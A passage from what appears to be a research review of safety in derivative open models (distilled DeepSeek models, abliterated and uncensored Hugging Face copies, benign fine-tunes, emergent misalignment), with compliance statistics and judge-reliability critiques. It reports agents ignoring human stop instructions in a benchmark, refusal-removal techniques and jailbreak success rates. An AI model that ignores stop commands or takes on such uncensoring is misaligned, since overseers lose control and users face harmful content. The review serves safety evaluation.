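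The paper suggests that distillation magnified small flaws in the teacher, o1-mini, against which jailbreaks succeeded 3.1% of the time. The experiment did not isolate that cause, and the unusual content of the training data could also matter, since a judge model classed a third of the refusals as borderline cases that mixed caution with help. The experiment shows that a safe teacher does not guarantee a safe student, even when every training example is a refusal. It does not show how a typical community model behaves, because hobbyists seldom choose refusals as their training data.

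### The "70b version" of R1

People sometimes mistake results for DeepSeek's distilled models for results about R1 because the names are similar. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, reported that "DeepSeek-R1 (70b version)" gave unsafe answers to 12% of 1,260 test prompts, against 1.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The 70b version is a distilled model, but the paper's title and much of its text present the result as one about R1.

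The only 70-billion-parameter model in the R1 series is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the larger of the two distilled Llama models, so that is the one the researchers tested. This fits their description of it as the second-largest of DeepSeek's first reasoning models. They explained that anything larger was incompatible with their computers. They ran it through Ollama, a program for running open-weight models locally, on a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. The model would take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, so they probably used a quantized copy, which is a further modification. Elsewhere the paper calls the same model DeepSeek-V1 and DeepSeek-V2.

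An automated tool generated the test prompts in November 2024. It wrote three for each combination of 14 subjects (such as terrorism and financial crime), six writing styles and five kinds of persuasion. GPT-3.5 labelled the answers, and the researchers then read every answer it had marked unsafe or uncertain. They confirmed 151 unsafe answers from the distilled Llama and 15 from o3-mini. They did not check the answers marked safe, so both counts could be too low.

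The distilled Llama ran with no filter, as a downloaded model normally does, but OpenAI's servers rejected 565 of the prompts (44.8%) with a policy warning, apparently before they reached o3-mini. The researchers counted these as safe. Among the 695 prompts that got through, 15 drew unsafe answers, a rate of 2.2%. The gap is still wide, but its size for the models alone is unknown because the filter probably removed some of the prompts most likely to draw unsafe answers. Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that their o3-mini result describes OpenAI's whole service.

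The 12% figure is therefore useful evidence about one popular derivative, in English, under conditions that a home user might reproduce. It doesn't measure R1 or the effect of distillation, because the researchers tested neither R1 nor Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the same prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' Chinese results, R1 refused about 67.6% of risky questions and the 70-billion-parameter distilled model refused 55.08%, which suggests that substituting the distilled model understates R1's safety. DeepSeek's own tests of R1, covered in a later section, are a more direct source. Any paper that reports on "R1" with a size other than 671 billion parameters needs the same check.

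### DeepSeek-V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale

Two models that DeepSeek released itself can also differ greatly in safety. DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale share an architecture and a size, but DeepSeek optimised Speciale for long chains of reasoning. Neither is a distilled model in the sense used above, and no outsider modified them. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) tested both in a comparison of 22 models.

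V3.2 complied with 0.33% of plain harmful requests and Speciale with 11.67%. The scores for each subject move in steps of two points, which implies 50 prompts on each of six subjects, or 300 in all. V3.2 would then have complied once and Speciale 35 times. The gap was widest for privacy, where Speciale complied with 26% of requests and V3.2 with none. Speciale complied with 14% of requests for hate speech and 14% for sexual content, compared with zero and 2% for V3.2. The models barely differed on physical and psychological harm, where Speciale complied with 2% of requests and V3.2 with none.

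Tong and colleagues then repeated the requests with five jailbreak methods. Compliance rose to 9.60% for V3.2 and 45.33% for Speciale, the highest rate of any model in that part of the test. In a separate test of AI agents, Speciale ignored human instructions to stop in every trial, as did GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, closed models from OpenAI and Google. V3.2 ignored them in 33% of trials.

Tong and colleagues interpret the difference as a trade-off in which specialising a fixed-size model for reasoning takes up capacity that safety would otherwise use. Their experiment cannot establish this because they compared finished models and did not vary the training. DeepSeek may simply have given Speciale less safety training. They also found low rates in some capable models. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, complied with 0.33% of plain requests and 0.73% under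 jailbreaks. Whatever the cause, the plain compliance rates of the two DeepSeek-V3.2 versions differ by 11 points before a tester or downstream developer modifies either one.

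## Tests of uncensored versions downloaded from model hubs

Few people have systematically tested uncensored models from model hubs. The widest test is in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj's 2025 paper, whose census found 8,608 candidate repositories. Sokhansanj put the same harmful requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified models with 19.2%. Smaller tests from 2026 cover newer Qwen models, and one measured how much accuracy a popular abliterated model had lost.

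### Choosing the models and the requests

Testing every repository in the census would have taken too much computing, so Sokhansanj used a program to pick 20. It kept models that could run on a personal computer and looked deliberately modified, and it skipped files in a format specific to Apple computers. It then ranked the candidates in each family by size, with extra weight for releases from the previous six months, and kept the top one from each family until it had 20.

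The published list does not quite fit this description. Ten of the 20 models have Qwen in their names, including two based on DeepSeek's distilled models. The program must have counted each Qwen version as a separate family or taken several models from one family. Most of the others come from Llama, Mistral or GLM, which is made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The test therefore covers Qwen fairly well but DeepSeek only through the two distilled models.

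The five controls are the developers' published versions of Qwen2.5 at 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 at 70 billion, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

Sokhansanj used DeepSeek's R1 to draft the requests, then reviewed and edited them into a set of 50. The set avoids well-known public collections of harmful requests because people may use those collections when they uncensor a model, and a high score would then partly reflect training on the same requests. However, R1's drafts influenced which kinds of harmful request the test covers, and one control and at least three of the modified models were trained on R1's output. Any resulting bias is hard to estimate.

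The requests cover drugs, phishing, hacking, racist and sexist claims, disinformation and manipulative product design, and all but three are free of jailbreak wording. Nearly half concern matters that Chinese law regulates, a little over a quarter concern EU law, and the rest would be objectionable anywhere. The requests that count as unsafe include a poem in support of Tibetan independence and a post that questions the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. Chinese rules restrict such content, but many readers elsewhere would want a model to write it. A high compliance rate, such as 80%, can therefore reflect weaker political censorship as well as greater danger.

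### What the modified models answered

The most compliant modified model answered nearly every request, and the models' compliance rates typically differed from the group average by about 11 percentage points. Compliance was not consistently related to size or compression. The sixth most compliant model has about 14 billion parameters, fewer than many that ranked below it, and the second most compliant is a copy quantized to 5 bits. Sokhansanj concludes that the technique used to uncensor a model and the training data for that technique matter more than the model's size.

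However, the 20 models covered a narrow range of sizes. The selection favoured large models, so none has fewer than 14 billion parameters, whereas the most common size in the census was about 8 billion. The finding is therefore reasonable evidence about mid-sized models but weak evidence about the small ones that people upload most often.

Models that combined several changes complied most often. The most compliant one is a merge, and one of its component models, which was also tested, refused more often. The most compliant derivative of Qwen2.5 had been abliterated and then trained further. Since the 20 models also differ in parent, size and maker, the test cannot isolate the effect of the technique.

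Compliance rose for every kind of request. It rose from almost zero to more than 75% for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, and rose least for biased or stereotyped content. Sokhansanj suggests that people who uncensor models may not make biased content a priority in their training data. That explanation fits fine-tuned models better than abliterated ones, and most of the models in the sample are abliterated. Alternatively, a model may stop refusing a racist question but dispute its premise, which a careful judge would not count as compliance. Zhao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models keep an internal signal of harm would be consistent with this, but nobody has checked it on these answers.

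A parent model's compliance did not reliably predict that of its derivatives. Llama derivatives were among the least compliant modified models, and Sokhansanj suggests that Llama's strong original safety training may be the reason. The Qwen results do not fit that explanation well, because the unmodified Qwen2.5 models complied even less often than Llama, yet some Qwen derivatives were among the most compliant.

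DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, by contrast, complied with 39% of the requests before anyone had uncensored it. No other control exceeded 18%, so it complied at least twice as often as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a control of the same size. Zhang and colleagues had found that the same two models' refusal rates in Chinese differed by only about 4.5 percentage points. The two tests used different languages, questions and judges, and either result could be unusual. The uncensored version of the distilled model complied with more than 39% of the requests, but it still ranked in the lower half of the modified models for compliance.

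Sokhansanj also found that the DeepSeek derivatives complied with 50% of the general requests, 74% of those about Chinese rules and 80% of those about EU rules. Qwen derivatives showed no such difference between the Chinese and EU requests, while derivatives of Western models complied more with the Chinese ones. Sokhansanj interprets this as a sign that developers train more deeply against some kinds of harm than others. The evidence is too weak to establish this, because the DeepSeek figures come from two models and the requests for one region may be easier to refuse.

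### Why the 61-point gap is not a before-and-after result

The headline result compares two groups of models, but most of the modified models had no parent among the controls. Judging by their names, only four of the 20 descend from a control: two abliterated Qwen2.5 models, a third that was trained further after abliteration, and the uncensored R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Three others come from Qwen3, but the test included no unmodified Qwen3. The closest control to the modified Llama 3.3 was a Llama 3.1.

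With only five controls, any one of them can also noticeably change their average. Leaving out the distilled DeepSeek model lowers it to about 14% and widens the gap with the modified models from 61 to 66 points. A different choice of controls could narrow the gap by a similar amount. The main finding would hold either way, because even the most permissive control complied about half as often as the average modified model.

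Finer comparisons are much less reliable because some categories contain only one or two requests, so the controls' rate for a category may rest on five or ten answers. The 30% baseline for EU misinformation, for instance, is probably three answers out of ten. The models' answers also varied randomly, so a second run would have given slightly different counts.

The selection program also checked for signs of deliberate modification and gave no weight to popularity. The 80% average therefore applies to models that someone appears to have uncensored on purpose, and is probably too high for the census as a whole.

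### The choice of judge

Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to label the test's roughly 1,250 answers after comparing five candidate judge models with human labels. For the comparison, Sokhansanj labelled 300 randomly chosen answers by hand, using six categories. The first column below shows how often each judge chose the same category as Sokhansanj, and the second shows how often they agreed on whether the answer complied.

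| Judge model | Same category | Same verdict on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 82.0% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71.7% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3% | 68.3% |

All five judges graded the same 300 answers with the same instructions. Llama 3.3 misjudged about 95 of them as compliant or non-compliant, while GPT-5 misjudged one.

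An inaccurate judge can make a real difference in compliance look smaller. If a judge had Llama's error rate here, 31.7%, and erred equally often on compliant and noncompliant answers, true compliance rates of 80% and 19.2% would appear as about 61% and 39%, and the gap would shrink from 61 points to 22. With gpt-oss-120B's error rate, the gap would be about 54 points. Real errors are seldom spread so evenly between the two kinds of answers. For example, a judge that mistakes hedged answers for refusals would mainly understate the compliance of uncensored models, which give more hedged answers.

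GPT-5's near-perfect agreement with Sokhansanj's labels calls for some caution. The two human annotators in Agnihotri and colleagues' study disagreed with each other more often than GPT-5 disagreed with Sokhansanj. Clear written definitions may explain the high agreement, but Sokhansanj did all the human labelling, and Sokhansanj's paper does not state whether this happened before or after Sokhansanj saw GPT-5's labels. GPT-5 applies the categories much as Sokhansanj does, but a second annotator might apply them differently.

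Tests that search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" can overstate how often a model refuses. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) mostly tested models that its author had abliterated, but included eight that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. It tested them on 972 harmful prompts from four public collections and a set of malicious-code requests. WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals and harmful content, labelled 6.4% of the eight models' answers as refusals, while a search for 33 stock phrases flagged 22.9%. Much of the difference probably comes from long answers that comply but add a warning or disclaimer, which the phrase search counts as a refusal.

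The two methods gave much closer results on the ten original models, at 80.2% and 82.8%. Their answer-by-answer agreement was 0.73 for the originals and 0.18 for the public abliterated models, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The drop is partly because the scale gives low values when nearly all the labels are the same. Even so, a phrase search that works acceptably on an original model can overstate how often a modified version still refuses.

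WildGuard is not a reliable reference either. Earlier research cited in the paper measured its agreement with human labels at 0.61 on the same scale, compared with 0.37 for phrase matching and about 0.81 for judge models fine-tuned for the task. Nobody checked the eight public models' answers by hand, so the true refusal rate could differ from both counts.

### What a popular abliterated Qwen3.5-27B lost

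Sokhansanj argues that removing a model's refusals does not have to reduce its ability. The test showed that the modified models still worked, but it offers little other support for this claim. The study did not give the models ordinary tasks. Of the modified models' answers, 2.6% were nonsense and 0.6% were errors, while the controls produced neither.

In 2026 an independent experimenter compared an abliterated copy of Qwen3.5-27B, which had about 216,000 downloads, with Alibaba's original and published the results online without peer review. On MMLU, an exam covering school and university subjects, the copy scored 83.78% and the original 84.44%. Among the subject groups, the humanities had the largest drop, 1.42 points, and one group rose by 0.48 points. Differences this small may be noise.

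TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, gave a clearer result. The experimenter measured whether the model prefers the single best answer and how much total probability it gives to the correct answers. The maker of the popular copy had called their own procedure crude, so the experimenter suspected that careless editing caused most of the loss and made a second copy with a more careful published procedure. The experimenter then ran the same tests on all three models.

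| Measure | Original | Popular copy | More careful copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, single best answer | 40.27% | 34.52% | 35.25% |
| TruthfulQA, all correct answers | 58.36% | 51.34% | 52.20% |
| Refusals of 39 harmful prompts | 35 | 7 | 0 |

The popular copy lost 5.75 points on the first measure, or 47 of the test's 817 questions, which is too many to attribute to chance. The experimenter had predicted that better editing would eliminate about three quarters of the loss, but it eliminated only about an eighth. The more carefully edited copy did better by just six questions, so the two copies scored nearly the same.

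The careful copy also refused less than the popular one, so leaving more refusals in place does not explain how it kept its accuracy. The refusal counts are rough because they come from 39 prompts and a phrase search. The experimenter read some of the careful copy's answers and confirmed that they actually complied.

These losses are larger than the 1.4 points that Arditi and colleagues measured for the largest first-generation Qwen, and close to or above 5.4 points, the largest loss among their 13 models. The experimenter suggests that Qwen3.5-27B's smaller size, heavier safety training or different internal design could explain the difference, but tested none of these. It is also unclear why truthfulness falls at all. Arditi and colleagues suggested the overlap with refused topics as a possible reason. The edit may also make the model more agreeable and so more likely to endorse common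 false beliefs.

The uncensored copy does about as well as the original on exam questions but more often chooses a popular myth, which a general exam would not reveal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compared public abliterated models with its own best abliterated versions of the same originals. The four public models that were most thoroughly abliterated by this comparison scored within one point of the originals on average across five tests. Those tests cover knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming, but not truthfulness, so this result is compatible with the copy choosing myths more often.

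### Files that differ in more than their weights

A downloaded derivative can also behave differently because of files that come with its weights, such as the chat template, which puts the user's words and the operator's instructions into the format the model learned in training. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* compared the original versions of Qwen3-30B and a Gemma 4 model with versions that the same uploader had abliterated. In an initial run, the template of one abliterated model garbled the operator's instructions, so that model received different text from its original.

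The Qwen copy also came with a different template, but the input it produced was the same length as the original's in all 1,080 comparisons, so the fault was in the Gemma pair. The researchers also used six sensitive prompts in Polish and English to confirm that the labels were broadly accurate. The originals refused nearly all of them, and the abliterated versions refused 0% to 17%.

Sokhansanj ran each model with the template in its own repository, as a home user would, and does not report checking that a derivative and its control received equivalent text. A faulty template is unlikely to explain much of a 61-point gap, but it could easily affect the ranking of individual models. Testing a downloaded version this way also measures the whole package, including its template, whereas a laboratory that edits the weights itself can hold everything else constant.

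### Which generations have independent tests

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026, and by November two public uncensored versions had independent test results. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the original model refused 89.9% of 972 harmful prompts. One abliterated version from the hub refused 1.4% and another refused 26.4%, so a single average for "uncensored Qwen3.8" would not be very informative.

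The figures from that test may not apply to other models on the hub, because the eight public models were comparisons for the study's own edited versions, not a representative sample. The study also turned off the models' written reasoning, although Qwen3.8-27B is set up to reason before it answers. The work on distilled models showed that refusals can arise during that reasoning, so a home user who leaves it on may see a different rate.

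Techyon's *Abliteration Forensics on Qwen3.6-27B*, a web summary of a technical report, describes tests of five public abliterated versions of Qwen3.6 on harmful requests, general knowledge and school mathematics. According to Techyon, how well a version stopped refusing and how well it kept its abilities both depended heavily on the technique. For Qwen3.5, the main independent evidence about a public version's refusals is the 39-prompt check on the 27-billion-parameter model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* mentions uncensored copies of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on the hub but does not test them.

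There is therefore some independent evidence on all three of these newer Qwen generations, but only for versions with 27 billion parameters. There appears to be none for the smaller versions, which more people can run, or for the largest ones.

Uncensored versions of DeepSeek models have been tested much less. The two uncensored versions of its distilled models in Sokhansanj's test are based on Qwen models, and no independent safety test of an uncensored version of the full R1, V3 or V4 seems to have been published. Size is a likely reason, at least for R1, which few hobbyists or laboratories have the computers to modify or test. Applying the 80% average to an uncensored V4 would mean extrapolating from much smaller models, most of them from other developers.

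## Audits of versions fine-tuned for ordinary purposes

Fine-tuning a model only to improve its code or specialist knowledge can still change its safety. Laboratory experiments have repeatedly found that harmless training data can weaken refusals, sometimes drastically. In the main audit of public Qwen derivatives, some complied with harmful requests more often than their parent model and others less often, while all four of the smallest refused harmless requests more often.

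### Harmless training data in the laboratory

The concern dates from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which reported that training on harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's safeguards, though less than training on harmful examples does. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) summarises two explanations. The 2023 researchers attributed the loss to forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned in safety training. Later research found that safety training often affects mainly the first few words of an answer, so a small change in how a model begins its answers can undo much of the safety training.

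Fine-tuning on very little data can make a model less safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes training Llama 3 models on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The standard chat model then complied with 75.4% of harmful requests. Two versions with extra safety alignment, which had complied with none beforehand, complied with 59.6% and 85.7%. Qwen2.5 showed the same trend. The models' recently acquired skills declined far less than their safety did.

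Ordinary datasets can also contain a few harmful examples that nobody noticed. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) mixed harmful examples into Alpaca, making up between 1% and 9% of the data. After standard fine-tuning on any of these mixtures, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 88% to 93% of harmful requests.

Other experiments found smaller and less consistent effects. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers hundreds of small Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models that researchers fine-tuned on harmless data in nine languages. Safety outcomes varied with the training and test languages, even when the training data had much the same meaning. A derivative that passes an English safety test may therefore fail the same test in another language. The changes in safety were also largely unrelated to changes in general ability, so ordinary benchmark scores would not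 reveal them.

### How Han and Takahashi chose and tested public models

The researchers in these experiments chose the data and trained the models themselves, but Han and Takahashi tested models that other people had already published. They started from a January 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face and ranked parent models with 1 to 2 billion parameters by number of derivatives. Four leading parents, including Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, had 2,688 derivatives between them.

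A keyword search cut these models to the 1,298 whose descriptions mentioned fine-tuning or safety. A language model then checked whether each description stated the task, the training method, the dataset and any safety measures. Qwen3-1.7B had 562 derivatives, of which 388 passed the keyword search and 26 documented all four points. Han and Takahashi picked a varied set by hand from the better-documented models. They dropped the DeepSeek and Gemma families before testing, so the audit contains no DeepSeek derivatives.

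The final set has four panels, each with an original release and its derivatives. Qwen3-1.7B has four derivatives, Llama-3.2-1B has eight, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.1-8B have four each.

The test combines 15 public benchmarks, for a total of 12,538 prompts. Of these, 4,239 test compliance with harmful requests, 4,162 test help with cyber misuse, 2,137 test over-refusal and 2,000 test general knowledge and reasoning. Han and Takahashi used about 60% of the prompts to build a safety patch and scored the models on the rest, roughly 5,000 prompts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is always better.

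Every model also received the same standing instructions, which told it to refuse unsafe requests. Someone who runs a model at home may not give it such instructions, and it may then comply with unsafe requests more often.

Three judge models, made by Alibaba, Meta and Google, labelled each answer, and the majority label was used. All three agreed on only 22.4% of 275,966 answers from patched models. Three judges choosing at random between two labels would all agree about 25% of the time. Another AI judge matched the majority on 95.4% of a sample of MMLU exam answers and 79.2% of HarmBench answers, but only 52.5% on a cybersecurity benchmark. For eight of the 15 benchmarks, the three judges saw the answer without the request, which probably made labelling harder.

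No human labelled a sample for comparison. Han and Takahashi treat the differences as evidence of direction rather than exact size, and differences of a few points should carry little weight.

### The four Qwen3-1.7B derivatives

The table gives each derivative's score minus its parent's, so a minus sign means that the derivative did worse.

| Derivative of Qwen3-1.7B | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
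|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Function-calling model | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
| Guardrail model | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Model trained on harmful data | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| Average | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |

The average change on harmful requests is close to zero because one large loss and one large gain nearly cancel out. Only the first two models are ordinary fine-tunes, and they changed in opposite directions.

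The code model, trained for competitive programming, did worse on everything. Its maker mentions no safety measures in the model's description. One of its two datasets is named after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so the model may be partly distilled. If so, it is one of the few distilled models from the hobbyist community with an independent before-and-after test.

The function-calling model, which was trained to issue commands to other software, complied with fewer harmful requests. It also refused many more harmless ones, so it may just have become more likely to refuse any request. Its description lists "refusal penalties" among its safety measures, which suggests its maker adjusted refusals on purpose.

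The original Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.4 on over-refusal, meaning that the judges counted more than half of its answers to harmless requests as refusals. The four derivatives averaged 26.3. Some of the refusals the judges counted are doubtful. When the testers asked for the birth date of Pikachu, a cartoon character, neither the original nor the function-calling model gave one. The original answered that it had no access to such data, and the judges accepted this. The function-calling model answered that it could not provide the information, and the judges called it a refusal.

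The guardrail model is designed to judge whether text breaks a set of rules. It answered some of the test prompts with verdicts instead of replies, and the judges still had to label these as compliance or refusal. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to how well it detects rule violations.

The model trained on harmful data lost surprisingly little safety. Its dataset may include many refusals of harmful requests, which would also explain why it refused harmless requests more often. A Llama-3.1-8B derivative trained on the same dataset showed a similar pattern, and its score rose 3.3 points on harmful requests and fell 19.8 points on over-refusal.

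### The Llama and larger Qwen panels

The averages for the four panels differ in size and sometimes in direction.

| Parent | Derivatives | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |

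The small Llama panel appears to show the clearest loss of safety, but the average depends heavily on which models it includes. Han and Takahashi counted Meta's base model, which has had no post-training, as one of the eight derivatives. Without it, the average loss shrinks from 4.9 to 3.1 points on harmful requests and from 4.8 to 0.6 on cyber misuse. The next largest loss, 14.2 points on harmful requests and 29.9 on cyber misuse, came from a model whose maker had trained it on a content-safety dataset.

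Excluding that model and an abliterated one leaves five, which were built for tasks such as programming, calling software and assessing cyber threats. On average, their scores fell by 1.1 points on harmful requests and rose by 5.0 on cyber misuse. Their over-refusal scores improved by 4.0 points, and their general ability scores fell by 9.7. These results are weak evidence of a general decline in safety, given how often the judges disagreed.

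General ability scores fell in every panel, but they are unreliable for the smallest models. The original Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 16.9, although random guessing would score about 25 on MMLU, one of the two tests used. The judges probably marked many answers wrong because of their format.

The Qwen3.5-27B panel contains only one ordinary fine-tune, a code model whose maker removed parts of the network before retraining it. The other three are an abliterated model, one trained to give in to harmful requests, and one retrained to change its political answers and refuse less. The code model lost 4.1 points on harmful requests and 20.9 on general ability. The judges labelled one of its replies to a harmful request as compliance although it was a string of punctuation marks, so some of its apparent loss of safety is probably broken output.

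The abliterated model in this panel lost only 6.4 points on harmful requests, while another abliterated copy of the same parent lost most of its refusals in the independent test described earlier. The two copies may differ, but the contrast suggests the audit's method is insensitive. The standing instruction to refuse and the noisy labels could both hide real changes. If so, the audit may also understate the effects of ordinary fine-tuning.

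All four code models across the panels did worse on harmful requests, by 3.1, 4.1, 13.3 and 13.5 points. This is probably because programming datasets contain few refusals, as was also true of the mathematics and code data used for DeepSeek's distilled models. Results for the three function-calling models were mixed, with one gaining 18.5 points and the others losing 1.1 and 5.7.

### Why the refusal direction predicted little

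Han and Takahashi looked for a way to detect damage without running thousands of prompts. A single direction inside a model strongly affects refusal, so they checked whether a large change in that direction goes with a large change in behaviour. They measured the direction in each derivative and its parent and calculated how similar the two were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

The similarity of the directions did not predict overall loss well. The Qwen3-1.7B code model had a similarity of 0.97 and the worst overall result in its panel. The function-calling model had the lowest similarity in the panel, 0.71, and the smallest overall loss. Across the 12 small derivatives, the rank correlation between similarity and overall loss was about −0.23, where −1 would mean that the least similar directions always went with the largest losses.

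Several features of the measurement help explain this. Fine-tuning mostly changed the weights at right angles to the refusal direction, so a model could change a great deal while its refusal direction stayed the same. Han and Takahashi also measured the direction at only one layer, near the middle of the network. Training the Qwen3.5-27B model to comply with harmful requests altered only later layers, so its similarity was 1.00. Using a different layer or averaging method changed the similarity by about 0.5 for several models.

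The overall loss they tried to predict is also a poor match because it averages the four kinds of test, so a model that complies with more harmful requests but refuses fewer harmless ones can show no overall loss. The direction might predict harmful compliance alone somewhat better, but it is discouraging that the code model had a similarity of 0.97 and still lost 13.5 points on that test.

### What the safety patch recovered and cost

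Han and Takahashi then used the refusal direction to repair derivatives. They estimated a safety direction from the parent and built a patch, a small change to the weights that strengthens this direction. Anyone with a derivative of the same parent can add the patch without training and remove it later. The method is abliteration in reverse. The researchers plan a staged release because a user could flip the patch's sign to weaken safeguards.

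The table shows how the main version of the patch changed the average scores of the unpatched derivatives.

| Panel | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |

On the small Llama models, the patch more than made up for the average loss on harmful requests. The small Qwen models had no such average loss, and their main problem was over-refusal, which the patch made slightly worse. On the larger Qwen models, the increased over-refusal and reduced general ability slightly outweighed the gains when all four scores counted equally. The Qwen code model, which needed repair most, improved by only 0.1 points overall.

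A stronger version of the patch raised the small Qwen models' cyber score by 26.8 points but cut their over-refusal score by 21.8, to 4.6 out of 100. By this measure, the models had become nearly useless for harmless requests that sound alarming. For the Qwen model trained on harmful data, switching the harmless prompts used to estimate the direction to ordinary Alpaca instructions turned a 4.2-point loss on over-refusal into a 4.5-point gain, but reduced the gain on harmful requests from 4.6 points to 1.6.

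The recovery figures depend on the judges too. On harmful requests, the Qwen3-1.7B panel gains 3.5 points under the majority label and 2.0 under the Llama judge alone, but loses 3.0 under the Qwen judge alone and 22.0 under the Gemma judge alone. Han and Takahashi did not test the patch against jailbreaks tailored to defeat it. The patch is a promising, cheap repair for some models, but a company that installs it still has to test the result.

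### Medical and financial fine-tunes

Two medical derivatives of Qwen3 models scored lower for safety than the originals in *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which used Japanese conversations that pressed models for unsafe medical help over several turns. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 and its derivative 4.50, while Qwen3-32B scored 6.40 and its derivative 4.85. The drop was greater for the larger model. Both derivatives come from the same maker, and another maker's medical training might have had a different effect.

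Refusal is only part of safety in medicine. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version trained further on medical texts, which did worse on every safety measure. In a test of how models handle contradictory information, the medical version switched to a wrong answer in 12 cases where a DeepSeek model stayed correct, while Qwen3-8B did so in 8. That difference is small, but the other measures point the same way.

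Medical training does not always have this effect. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety consistently improved in one family of medical models and deteriorated in three others. *FinGuard* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3-8B trained to detect breaches of financial rules also became slightly better at detecting unsafe content in general, with its score on requests rising from 79.18 to 81.00. This score measures how well the model classifies text, not whether it would refuse a harmful request.

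### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. After they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Refusal tests alone can miss this because they use harmful requests, and the model gave these answers to innocent questions.

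*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) notes that, in the original study, training on insecure code caused the strongest misalignment in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Qwen model specialised for programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user's request said that it was for teaching or research.

Giordani proposes that training on insecure code erodes earlier safety training. In one example, the base version of the Qwen model and the version trained on insecure code both assigned a high probability to a harmful answer, while the normal chat version assigned it a much lower one. The pattern held on other data, but Giordani does not claim to have proved the cause. Others attribute the effect to a misaligned persona already in the model, which the training strengthens.

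*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training GPT-4o on wrong advice can cause more misalignment than training it on insecure code, and that subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) alternated good and bad training data for Qwen2.5-14B. The rate of misaligned answers rose sharply as soon as training on bad medical advice began. It then fluctuated, more strongly if the model had first been trained on good data, so a measurement at a single point in training can be misleading.

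Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code and incorrect financial advice, and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 prompts. They excluded prompts on the same subject as the training data. Their score is the increase in a model's rate of misbehaviour divided by the largest increase possible. For example, a model that misbehaved in 10% of answers before training and 31% afterwards would score about 0.23, because its rate rose 21 points out of a possible 90.

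| Average over the 13 datasets | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight behaviours | 0.236 | 0.197 | 0.001 |
| Deception | 0.408 | 0.334 | 0.005 |
| Invented facts | 0.320 | 0.262 | 0.003 |
| Discrimination | 0.245 | 0.170 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.172 | 0.088 | 0.000 |
| Change in share of coherent answers | −26.5 points | −12.9 points | −0.1 points |

The two Qwen3 models were moderately susceptible. The most affected of the eight models, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.565. Qwen3-8B also gave many more incoherent answers after training. Domingues and colleagues left these out of the behaviour scores, so that model's scores are based on fewer and possibly unrepresentative answers.

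Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, but this may not mean it is robust. Its design differs from that of the other models, and the training method could not alter one of the main pathways in 48 of its 64 layers. A developer who retrained all the weights might get a different result. Each model also had only one training run per dataset.

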